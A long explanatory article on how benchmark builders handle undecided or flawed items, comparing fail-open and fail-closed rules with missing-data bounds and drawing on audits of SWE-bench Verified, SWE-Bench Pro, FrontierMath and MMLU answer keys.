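In this example, the two errors are about equal in size when two-thirds of the undecided items are sound. If the flawed items are too easy (F = 95%), fail-open already has the smaller error when half of the undecided items are sound.

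### When the order of two models changes

A hypothetical second model scores 78% on the accepted items, 70% on the sound undecided items and 10% on the flawed ones. It scores 616 out of 800, or 77.0%, on the target set, slightly better than the first model. On a fail-closed benchmark, it scores two points lower than the first model, at 78% against 80%.

Fail-open ranks the two models correctly in this case, with 69.6% for the second and 68.9% for the first, though both scores are more than 7 points too low. The models do equally badly on the flawed items, so keeping those items shrinks the gap between them without reversing it. The order would change only if the first model scored more than 6 points higher than the second on the flawed items, which could happen if, for example, it had learned some of the wrong answer keys in training.

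For excluded items, Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives a general condition. Let W be the share of the target set that the benchmark leaves out. Then the difference between two models on the target set is

(1 − W) × difference on kept items + W × difference on excluded items

The order therefore reverses exactly when the leading model's advantage falls from the kept items to the excluded items by more than its lead on the kept items divided by W. In the example, the lead is 2 points and W is 0.125, so the advantage must fall by more than 16 points. The first model is 2 points ahead on the accepted items and 20 points behind on the sound undecided ones, a fall of 22 points, so the order reverses. If the published lead had been half a point, a fall of just over 4 points would have been enough.

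The condition applies to any score that is an average over items, whatever the reason for the exclusion. Li tested a version of it on WN18RR, a benchmark where models fill in missing relations between word meanings from the lexical database WordNet. The benchmark's builders had left out many word meanings, which Li could recover from WordNet. These made up 63% of the possible answers to an average question. With only the kept answers as candidates, the model DistMult led the model ConvE by 0.0057 on a measure of how often the right answer outranks a wrong one. With all the candidates restored, ConvE led by 0.0104. The break-even change in the gap was 0.0090, and the actual change was 0.0253.

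That was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models. It disappeared when Li reweighted the restored entries so that rare words counted for less, and it did not appear on a second common measure. Li also compared three filtered coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, with the larger sets they came from and could not establish any reversals. *MMGist* (2026), which presents a benchmark for models that read both images and text, reports a similar result. Cutting the benchmark from 23,250 items to 7,262 lowered the average score of 27 models by 20.3 points, but the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98, and the top three models stayed the same. A filter can evidently change every score a lot without changing the ranking much, provided that it changes them all by similar amounts.

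The order of two closely scored models is less stable than the overall ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 items with different mixtures of subjects and found that changing the mixture could reverse the order of two models even where the overall ranking held up. The break-even condition explains why, since a small lead cannot survive as large a shift on the excluded items as a large lead can. This matters because readers tend to consult a ranking when the leading models are close.

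### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

Dropping undecided items leaves a model's score unbiased whenever A equals S, as the formulas show. The builder normally does not know S, so they need some other reason to believe that it equals A. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out general conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to be missing. Building on this work, later writers describe three kinds of missingness. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates them with a weighing scale, and each has a counterpart in benchmark filtering.

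Data are missing completely at random if every value has the same chance of being missing, as when a weighing scale's batteries run out. A brief network outage during filtering is much the same, as long as the order of the items is unrelated to their content. S then differs from A only by chance, and dropping the lost items only reduces precision.

Data are "missing at random", as distinct from "missing completely at random", if the chance of being missing depends only on something the analyst has recorded. For example, a filter might time out more often on long tasks than on short ones, but at random among tasks of the same length. Dropping the undecided items then biases the score because long tasks are underrepresented, but the builder can correct this by giving more weight to the long tasks that remain.

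The first model's figures fit this case if it scores 90% on short tasks and 40% on long ones. The 700 accepted items could be 560 short tasks and 140 long ones, for a score of 80%. The 100 sound undecided items would then be 20 short tasks and 80 long ones, for a score of 50%. The target set therefore has 580 short tasks and 220 long ones. Weighting the 90% and 40% scores by those counts gives the correct figure of 76.25% without using any results from the undecided items.

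In practice, the calculation needs the number of sound tasks of each length, but the builder knows only the number of undecided ones. If the builder assumed that all 200 undecided tasks were sound, and 40 were short and 160 long, the weighted score would be 73.3%. A more serious obstacle arises if the filter times out on every long task, because no long tasks remain to be given extra weight. Li makes the same point about builders' fixed rules, which always remove certain kinds of item.

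Data are missing not at random when a value's chance of being missing is still related to the value itself after accounting for everything recorded. For example, a scale may fail more often with heavy objects. Similarly, a language model acting as a filter may reach no verdict on the problems it cannot solve, which other models will probably also get wrong. Dropping the undecided items or weighting the accepted ones can then bias the score, because the accepted items don't show how the undecided ones differ.

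Some missing verdicts follow a pattern even though they look random in a log. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had several judges score 1,200 responses connected with an AI dental hygiene coach on seven qualities each. One judge, a Qwen model, failed to give a usable score in 54 of 8,400 cases. Of those failures, 25 were on one quality, how well the response followed instructions, and 19 of the 25 were on responses from another Qwen model. Rerunning the missing cases on the self-hosted judges left the same scores missing. Another judge's failures were concentrated in longer prompts.

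*Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of the Causal Effect Under Outcome-Independent MNAR Confounding* (2024) uses simulations to show how missing data can affect estimates of whether a treatment works. Dropping incomplete records gave unbiased estimates when data were missing completely at random, but biased ones when data were missing at random or missing not at random. Filling the gaps with values predicted from the complete records, a standard remedy, worked when data were missing at random. It failed when data were missing not at random, and both methods then sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

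Dropping undecided items removes the same items for every model, but it can bias some models' scores more than others. In the example, A and S differ by 30 points for the first model and by 8 for the second, so dropping the same 100 sound items inflates the first model's score by 3.75 points and the second's by 1. Checking a filter's effect on one model is therefore not enough to show that it is harmless to the others.

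### Worst-case bounds

A builder who cannot justify any assumption about the missing items can still report the lowest and highest scores consistent with the data. The economist Manski (2003) developed the theory of such worst-case bounds in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. He separates the problem of not knowing some people's outcomes from the problem of knowing the outcomes but not whether some people belong to the group of interest. In a benchmark, a missing grade is an example of the first problem, and an undecided item that the model has answered is an example of the second.

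Missing grades are the easier problem because the denominator is fixed. In the earlier example of programs that strip scripts out of web pages, 4 of 85 grades were missing. The lower bound is the score under the closed rule for grades, 60%, and the upper bound is the score under the open rule, 64.7%. The width of the range always equals the share of missing grades.

With undecided items, the denominator also varies. Of the 200 undecided items in the main example, the first model gets 60 right (50 sound and 10 flawed) and 140 wrong. The builder can see these grades but does not know which items are sound. The target score is lowest, at 560 out of 840 (66.7%), if the sound undecided items are exactly the 140 the model got wrong, and highest, at 620 out of 760 (81.6%), if they are exactly the 60 it got right. Any other combination gives a score in between.

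Calculating these bounds requires running the model on the undecided items and grading its answers. If the builder discards the items first, the score could be anywhere from 62.2%, if all 200 are sound and the model would have got them all wrong, to 84.4%, if all 200 are sound and it would have got them all right. Running the model therefore narrows the range from about 22 points to about 15. When a task's environment crashes on every attempt, though, neither the grade nor the item's status is known, so only the wider range is available.

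For the second model, which gets 80 of the undecided items right, the bounds are 66.6% and 80.3%. These overlap almost completely with the first model's bounds, but comparing the two ranges separately is too cautious, because each item is either sound for both models or sound for neither. The second model is 14 correct answers behind on the accepted items, so it moves ahead if it leads by more than 14 on the undecided items that are sound. At least 20 undecided items were answered correctly only by the second model. We can't determine the order from worst-case bounds, because the second model is ahead if only those items are sound, and the first is ahead if none of the undecided items are.

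Li proves a stronger version for cases where nobody has scored the models on the excluded part. If that part is more than half of what the benchmark is supposed to cover, even the largest lead on the kept part doesn't determine which model is better overall.

### Are bounds this wide worth reporting?

A score of "somewhere between 67% and 82%" is little help to someone choosing a model. In *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, Jiang and Ding (2018) concede that worst-case bounds are often too wide to be informative. To narrow them in a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi, they use the type of missingness. Benchmark builders could similarly record why each item went undecided, then treat items lost to an outage as a random selection and apply worst-case bounds only to refusals and ties.

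An estimate of p, which could come from reviewing a sample of the undecided items, would also narrow the bounds. If the builder knew that exactly 100 of the 200 undecided items were sound, but not which ones, the first model's bounds would shrink to 70.0% and 77.5%. Without extra information, the bounds cannot be narrowed. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows this for missing outcomes, where the range closes to a single value only if nothing is missing.

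Manski defends wide bounds by arguing that a single number is not better founded just because it is more convenient. Under what he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them. Manski (2022) uses this argument in *Inference with Imputed Data* to criticise the habit of filling gaps with invented values. Analysts usually assume that the data are missing at random, which the data cannot confirm or refute. He quotes a rare candid admission from the US Census Bureau, which filled gaps in its American Housing Survey by copying answers from similar households and said it did not know how close the copies were to the truth.

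The criticism also applies to fail-closed benchmarks, even though dropping an item doesn't seem to involve making anything up. A reader who takes the published 80% as the model's score on the whole target set is assuming that the model would also score 80% on the sound items the filter dropped. This is the same assumption the Census Bureau makes, but here nobody has written it down.

If an analyst must report a single number and has no credible assumption about the missing outcomes, Manski suggests the midpoint of the bounds, because it has the smallest possible worst-case error. The same reasoning gives the first model a score of 74.1%, which is at most 7.5 points from the true score. The fail-closed score could be off by up to 13.3 points and the fail-open score by up to 12.7. The midpoint is a poor choice if the builder has evidence about the undecided items, since it ignores that evidence.

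In a later paper, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) acknowledges that many scientists still prefer exact estimates and blames incentives that reward strong findings. For benchmarks, a reasonable compromise is to publish the bounds alongside the ordinary score, so that readers can see whether the undecided items could affect the comparison they care about.

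### When the filter's verdicts are wrong

We have assumed so far that the filter accepts only sound items and rejects only flawed ones. Real filters also accept some flawed items and reject some sound ones, and these errors can add to the bias from undecided items or cancel it.

Suppose that 40 of the 700 accepted items are flawed and that the first model gets only 4 of them right. That flaw rate, 5.7%, is within the range that Epoch AI estimated for SWE-bench Verified. Of the model's 560 correct answers on the accepted items, 556 are on the 660 sound ones. Adding the sound undecided items gives a target score of 606 out of 760, or 79.7%. The fail-closed score of 80% is close to the target only because two errors happen to cancel. Dropping hard sound items raised the score, and accepting flawed items that the model mostly got wrong lowered it. If 70 of the accepted items were flawed and the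 model got 7 of them right, the target score would be 82.6% and the fail-closed score would be too low.

Wrongly rejected items are left out of the score, just as undecided items are under a fail-closed rule. If all the accepted items were sound, 20 of the 100 rejected items were also sound, and the model would have got half of those 20 right, the target score would be 75.6%. The fail-closed bias would grow from 3.75 points to 4.4.

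Bounds can allow for such mistakes if the builder can limit how many there are. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) does this for language models that label data, using limits on the labeller's error rates to bound the quantity of interest. In the example, suppose the builder is confident that no more than 5% of the accepted items are flawed, and that all the rejected ones are. The target score is then lowest if 35 of the model's correct answers were on flawed items, and highest if 35 of its wrong answers were. The first model's range widens from 66.7–81.6% to 65.2–85.5%. Most of the extra width is at the top because the model has far fewer wrong answers than correct ones on the accepted items, so removing 35 wrong answers changes the score more than removing 35 correct ones.

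Grades can also be wrong, which changes A, S and F themselves. Fiedler gives the standard formula for a judge that marks answers right or wrong:

Reported score = true score × q₁ + (1 − true score) × (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If q₁ is 95% and q₀ is 90%, a true score of 76.25% becomes a reported score of 74.8%. A judge with the same error rates for every model shrinks the gaps between models but keeps their order, as long as it does better than chance.

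However, a judge's error rates often differ between the models it scores. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The true gap was only 0.3 points, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put the wrong model ahead by 4.6 points. On biology questions, judge accuracy differed even more between the two models. The sum q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Errors this large would far outweigh the effect of most undecided items, so a builder who uses a weak judge has little to gain from a careful rule for missing verdicts.

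### What dropping items costs in precision

Even when items go missing completely at random, a smaller benchmark gives a less precise score. If the items are a sample from a larger body of possible questions, the usual 95% margin of error for a score T on n items is

1.96 × √[T(1 − T) / n]

For a score of 80%, the margin of error is 2.8 points with 800 items and 3.0 points with 700. Losing an eighth of the sound items therefore widens it by only 7%, while losing half would widen it by 41%.

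Keeping only complete records can discard a larger share of the data than the share of verdicts that are missing. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 0.6% of the Qwen judge's scores were missing, but they were spread over 53 of the 1,200 responses. Keeping only responses with every score would drop 4.4% of the responses because of this judge alone.

In small benchmarks the margin is already wide. Going from 40 items to 35 raises it from 12.4 points to 13.3, again for a score of 80%. The formula also becomes unreliable. A model that answers all 20 questions of a test correctly gets a margin of zero, as if its ability were known exactly. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred items. That paper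 computes alternative intervals for a real 20-question test in which models have to spell out words with 26 single-letter tools.

Builders of small benchmarks may reasonably accept some bias to keep more items. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar tradeoff when combining a few human grades with many from a judge. It restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which can bias the estimate but makes it less variable. The estimate's average squared error, which includes both bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than with the simpler alternatives.

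Large benchmarks have less reason to make this exchange. In the main example, the fail-closed score of 80% has a margin of error of 3.0 points, so its interval of 77.0% to 83.0% already excludes the target score of 76.25%. With 10,000 candidates in the same proportions, the margin would fall to 0.9 points, but the bias would still be 3.75 points.

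## Filters for broken items: what audits of benchmarks found

Benchmark builders rarely know how many of their undecided items are sound or how models would score on the flawed ones, but audits of published benchmarks give some idea of both. SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks from open-source Python projects, has the longest audit record. OpenAI had developers filter it in 2024, audited the filtered version in February 2026, and later that year audited the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement.

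### The rule behind SWE-bench Verified

Each project's developers wrote the tests for their own fix, so a test can check for details that the problem description never mentions, and the model never sees the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the library scikit-learn. The description reports that the code ignores a certain setting. The test passes only if the repaired code issues a warning with specific wording, which the original developers had settled on in a discussion that the model cannot read.

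To find such tasks, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each. Each developer gave a task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for whether the description left out too much and one for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A 0 or 1 meant a minor problem at most, and a 2 or 3 meant a severe one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three developers gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major fault.

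A task could therefore pass with three ratings of 1, but a single rating of 2 removed it even if the other two developers rated it 0. When the developers disagreed about whether a problem was severe, the rule failed closed by dropping the task.

The rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 539. OpenAI described the filtering as "likely to be overzealous" but accepted this in order to be more confident in the remaining tasks. The final 500 include as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, plus a random selection from the rest.

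Even so, the benchmark became easier. The developers estimated that 22.2% of the screened tasks would take an hour or more, compared with 9% of the final set (45 tasks). Since OpenAI kept as many long tasks as it could, those 45 are probably all that survived out of about 377. If so, the filter removed 88% of the long tasks and 63% of the short ones. Long tasks may really be flawed more often, because a bigger change creates more chances for a mismatch between the description and the tests, but we can't tell from the ratings whether that's the reason or the developers simply found more to object to in them.

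GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. To check whether the easier mix of tasks explained the rise, OpenAI compared scores within each band of difficulty. A change of mix alone would not have changed those scores, but they rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which have the most tasks. This is decent evidence that the filter removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones, though the bands are wide enough that it could have removed some of both within each.

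The two scores also allow an estimate of how many discarded tasks GPT-4o solved. If it had solved none, keeping only 31.7% of the tasks would have raised its score to about 50%. Its score rose only to 33.2%, which implies that it solved around 8% of the discarded tasks. The estimate is rough because OpenAI introduced a more reliable testing environment at the same time, and because the final selection favoured long tasks. Still, a fairly weak model could evidently pass some of the discarded tasks.

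### Flawed tasks that no one had doubted

By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limitations of the models explained the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

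An audit of 138 tasks found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker Pylint fail any repair that doesn't contain a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single problem, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

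At least 16.4% of the benchmark was therefore flawed, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, not far above the best published score. However, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with help from what the model had seen in training, so the flaws did not set a firm limit on the top models' scores.

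A strict default for undecided items could not have kept out the 82 flawed tasks. The 2024 rule removed a task if any one developer rated its description or tests 2, so all three developers must have rated both 0 or 1 for each of the 82. They agreed that none of these tasks had a severe fault, so there was no disagreement for a default to resolve.

An automatic filter can fail in the same way even at its strictest setting. In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) tested a method for adding the contents of documents to a language model's knowledge, using questions about two technical manuals. Some of the question-and-answer pairs were incomplete or made no sense out of context. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B rate every pair from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and kept only the pairs that scored 10. This cut one set from 425 pairs to 313 and the other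 from 2,269 to 1,554.

Human experts had separately labelled 100 of the pairs and judged 24 of them ill-formed. The filter removed 17 of these 24 (about 71%). The other seven had received a perfect rating.

The study doesn't report how many sound pairs the filter removed, but its other figures allow an estimate. If the sample is typical of each manual, about 757 of the 2,694 pairs were ill-formed, and the filter removed about 536 of them. It removed 827 pairs in total, so about 290 of those were sound, or 15% of all sound pairs. About 12% of the pairs it kept would still be ill-formed. These estimates rest on only 24 ill-formed pairs, so they could be far off. But the filter clearly both removed sound pairs and kept ill-formed ones. The threshold was already 10, the top of the scale, so Bhushan and colleagues could not have removed more ill-formed pairs by raising it, and would have needed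 a better judge or a different kind of second check.

### Audits that start from failures

OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. This is an efficient way to find unfair tests, since a strong model's repeated failure suggests that something is wrong. But it misses tests that are too weak, because if the tests accept incorrect repairs, the model passes repeatedly and the task is never audited. The figure of 82 is therefore a minimum for faults that lower scores, and the audit provides almost no information about faults that raise them.

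Removing only one kind of fault can leave a score about as wrong as before. In an invented benchmark of 500 tasks, 420 are sound, and a model solves 294 of those, or 70%. Another 40 tasks have tests so strict that every repair fails, and the last 40 have tests so weak that every repair passes. The published score is 334 out of 500, or 66.8%, which is 3.2 points too low. The builder then audits the failures, finds the 40 strict tasks and drops them, which removes half of the flawed tasks. The score becomes 334 out of 460, or 72.6%, which is 2.6 points too high.

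A rise in scores after a clean-up is weak evidence that the benchmark has improved, because dropping tasks that models fail raises scores whether the tasks were flawed or merely hard.

### The SWE-Bench Pro tasks that got no second look

In February OpenAI advised other developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, a similar benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, but it withdrew that advice later in the year. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which had led the company to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

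In this audit, an automatic filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined those 286. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the surrounding code several times, and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 tasks broken. In the other, five engineers looked at each task, first forming their own opinions from the description, the tests and the reference solution. They judged 249 broken.

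The engineers considered at least 49 tasks broken that the agent review did not. Anyone publishing a cleaned version of the benchmark would have to decide whether to keep them. Dropping every task that either review judged broken would leave at most 482, while dropping only those that both judged broken would leave at least 531. The overall estimate of 30% lies between the two reviews' counts of broken tasks, but it doesn't identify which tasks are broken. The engineers also did not clear the 37 flagged tasks outside their total of 249, because "not broken" was not their most common label for any of the 286 flagged tasks.

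The agents may have been more lenient because they could read the rest of the project's code, and an instruction that looks incomplete on its own is sometimes clear to someone who knows the project's conventions. OpenAI mentions this advantage but interprets the gap as a sign that the agent review was conservative and undercounted faults. Either explanation is possible without a third opinion on the disputed tasks.

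The other 445 tasks are a larger source of uncertainty. The first filter did not flag them, so neither the agents nor the engineers examined them further, and they stayed in the benchmark by default. The 30% estimate in effect counts all of them as sound. If one in ten were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark. Reviewing even 50 randomly chosen unflagged tasks would have given some idea of how many broken ones the first filter missed.

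Weak tests are the most likely fault among the unflagged tasks, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Some direct evidence also suggests that the automated part of the audit was poor at spotting them. The agent review found weak tests in flagged tasks that made up 4.1% of the whole benchmark, while the engineers found them in flagged tasks that made up 9.4%. The two reviews differed more on weak tests than on any other kind of fault.

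### Checking the questions that every model solves

Two other audits in 2026 deliberately included items on which models did well. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, first tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions. It then had experts review the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly, mixed with 20 that every model had answered correctly, without telling them which were which. After the reviews, it withheld 21 of the 40 questions from scoring, two for removal and 19 for revision. The other 340 questions stayed in the benchmark without this review.

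*BioEVAL* also set rules in advance for questions on which the reviewers reached no verdict. A question with fewer than three votes stayed in if no reviewer objected. If the panel split, with less than two-thirds in favour of keeping the question, it went back for revision and did not count towards scores in the meantime. This distinction is sensible because an expert's objection is some evidence against a question, whereas a shortage of votes is no evidence either way.

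*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning in twelve models, used an AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, to check the answer keys for 612 questions. The four leading models disagreed on 445 of these, all twelve models missed 107, and the other 60 were a random sample of those that all twelve got right. The auditor saw only the question, the options and the key, and had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then looked at every flagged question, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

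That rule is the reverse of the one behind SWE-bench Verified, where one objection out of three was enough to remove a task. Here, a single defender could save a question that the auditor had flagged, and did so for 11 of the 136, which left 125 flagged.

Sixty of those 125 were questions on which the leading models disagreed, at least 59 were questions that every model missed, and at most six came from the 60 questions that every model solved. Looking at failures is therefore a fairly efficient way to find bad answer keys in a multiple-choice test, at least with an AI auditor. This makes sense because a wrong key normally causes right answers to be marked wrong. The argument doesn't carry over to programming tasks, where the fault can just as easily lie in a test that accepts incorrect solutions.

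The AI auditor is the weak point because it may well agree with a wrong answer key that all twelve models accept, whether they share a misconception or have learned the key itself. Human reviewers, as in *BioEVAL*, are a better check on items where all the models agree with the key.

Of the 60 flagged questions that had divided the leading models, only four had a wrong key and two had an outdated one. Another 15 had a second, equally defensible option, and 39 were ambiguous. Many of these are borderline cases on which clinicians might disagree, and *From Small to Large* makes all the flagged questions available for clinicians to review. Dropping the 125 raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but barely changed the ranking, although it separated two DeepSeek models that had been tied.

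### When all the models disagree with the key

A December 2026 preprint by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models' agreement more directly. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the answer key. One of these questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. The models all answered that net exports fall and GDP does not change.

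Yue and Vance resolved 63 of the 69 disputes, and the answer key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61. In one of the other two, no option was fully correct, and in the second, experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had picked. An earlier expert review, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), had already dealt with 34 of the disputes. It found faults ranging from answers copied wrongly into the key to questions that lacked necessary context.

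Unanimous disagreement is a very precise signal of a wrong key, but it misses many errors. The 2024 review had corrected 85 keys among the questions that Yue and Vance used, and all twelve models disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases. A builder who relied on this signal alone would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

Six disputes remained unresolved. All twelve models are marked wrong on all six items, so dropping these items rather than keeping them would raise each model's score by about a tenth of a point at most.

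Correcting the 63 wrong keys leaves the gaps between the twelve models unchanged. The models all gave the same answers to these items, so the correction adds 61 right answers, or 1.1 percentage points, to every model's score. EconoTimes reports that the preprint presents defective keys as a threat to comparisons between models. Defective keys can change how models rank, but only on items where the models give different answers, and an audit that looks for unanimous answers cannot find those items.

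### Repairing items instead of dropping them

Benchmark builders who find a faulty item can often correct it instead of dropping it or keeping it as it is. The largest recent example is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. It has four tiers of problems, the fourth at research level.

Epoch AI at first recorded errors in FrontierMath as it came across them. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported a 2% known rate of uncorrected errors and a conservative estimate of 10% for the true rate. Epoch AI then systematically reviewed the problems with the help of AI. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these errors were genuine. After people had also checked the problems, the figure was 42%.

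The gap between 2% and 42% is some evidence against one argument for failing open, that people will find the bad items in a published benchmark as they use it. Most FrontierMath problems are private, which limits how many people can notice a mistake. Still, FrontierMath is well known and has expert authors and an attentive owner, yet two-fifths of its problems had errors, and the owner's supposedly cautious estimate was a quarter of the true figure.

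According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems on 12 June 2026 and removed 12 others, leaving 338. Dropping every problem with an error would have left 203.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Repair worked less well in the hardest tier. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, but only 5 of the 128 in Tiers 1 to 3, presumably because broken research problems are harder to fix. Tier 4 lost 14% of its problems, while the rest of the set lost less than 2%. The numbers are small, but the pattern is similar to the loss of long tasks from SWE-bench. A score for the whole set would now give slightly more weight to the easier tiers, though the loss is easier to see because Epoch AI publishes Tier 4 as a separate expansion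 set.

All scores rose after the FrontierMath revision and the rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcement.

*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) measured such a rise more precisely, on a benchmark of office tasks for AI agents. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, with the same sampling method. The revision changed the wording or expected result of 56 tasks, about 8% of the total. Including changes to the data and grading that affected whether a correct attempt could pass, the revision affected about 14% of tasks. This eight-point gain from repairs alone is as large as many of the gains developers announce for new models, so *WorkBench Revisited* warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

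How much work a repair creates depends on which part of the item was wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), which revises benchmarks in which models must apply written rules, distinguishes repairs that change the model's input from those that don't. If only the answer key or the grading code was wrong, the builder can regrade the old answers. If the repair restores a missing passage or changes the question, every model has to take the item again. For example, one airline task permitted several ways to allocate baggage but didn't specify which to choose. Adding an instruction to find the cheapest allocation removes the ambiguity, but also turns the item into a different task.

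Repairs can also be faulty, especially when a model makes them. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, three models rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The share of questions with at least two writing flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but between 56% and 68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws. These percentages are approximate because the software that counted the flaws makes mistakes, but they are high enough that a builder should treat a repaired item as a new candidate and filter it again. Some repaired items will still be undecided, so the builder will need a default rule for keeping or dropping them.

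### Two rules for the same borderline tasks

None of these audits compares dropping undecided items with keeping them on the same set of items. Each reports results under a single rule, or none. The audits are good evidence of how common flaws are and whether they raise or lower scores, but they can't show whether the opposite rule would have given a score closer to the one on the target set.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to comparing the two kinds of filter. It used AI to audit several benchmarks and graded the faults it found as "Major" or "Minor", with "Minor" covering tasks that are ambiguous or only partly broken. For five benchmarks with published results on each task, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, it then recalculated every model's score twice, once after dropping all the flagged tasks and once after dropping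 those with major faults but keeping the borderline ones.

Both rules raised the average score on all five benchmarks, and the stricter rule, which also drops borderline tasks, always raised it more. The stricter rule added about 13 points on DABstep, where the change was largest, and several points on the three SWE-bench sets. The default for borderline tasks can therefore noticeably change published scores.

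It is unclear which figure is closer to the truth. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* concludes that the minor faults matter, because the tasks that contain them account for a good part of the headline score. But dropping those tasks would raise scores just as much if most of them were sound and simply hard. To find out, experts would have to examine each borderline task and decide whether it is sound, then compare the score under each rule with the score on the sound tasks alone.

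Model rankings hardly changed in most of these audits, but *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second after a revision. Models near the top of an almost solved benchmark may differ on only a handful of items. If most of those items are faulty, the models' order depends mostly on which ones happened to match the faulty answer keys.

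## Filters that require judges or annotators to agree

Many benchmark builders collect votes from several judges or annotators instead of trusting one, and set a threshold for agreement. A simple majority is more than half of the votes, a supermajority is a larger share, such as three-quarters, and unanimity is all of them. The judges may vote on whether an item is sound or on which answer is correct. In either case, the filter has no verdict if no option reaches the threshold, even when every judge gave a clear answer.

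Five judges who each vote to accept or reject an item can split in six ways:

| Accept–reject | Majority (3 of 5) | Supermajority (4 of 5) | Unanimity (5 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 4–1 | Accept | Accept | Undecided |
| 3–2 | Accept | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2–3 | Reject | Undecided | Undecided |
| 1–4 | Reject | Reject | Undecided |
| 0–5 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

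A stricter agreement threshold can leave more items undecided, so the default affects more items. Under unanimity, a fail-closed filter keeps an item only if all five judges vote to keep it, while a fail-open filter keeps it unless all five vote to drop it. Majority voting always gives a verdict here because the number of judges is odd and there are two options. If one judge refuses, the others can split 2–2.

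A stricter threshold also removes some kinds of item faster than others. Suppose that each judge accepts 90% of easy sound items, 70% of hard sound items and 30% of flawed items, and that the judges make their mistakes independently. A fail-closed filter then admits these shares:

| Kind of item | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and sound | 99.1% | 91.9% | 59.0% |
| Hard and sound | 83.7% | 52.8% | 16.8% |
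| Flawed | 16.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |

Unanimity keeps out nearly all the flawed items, but it also removes five-sixths of the hard sound ones.

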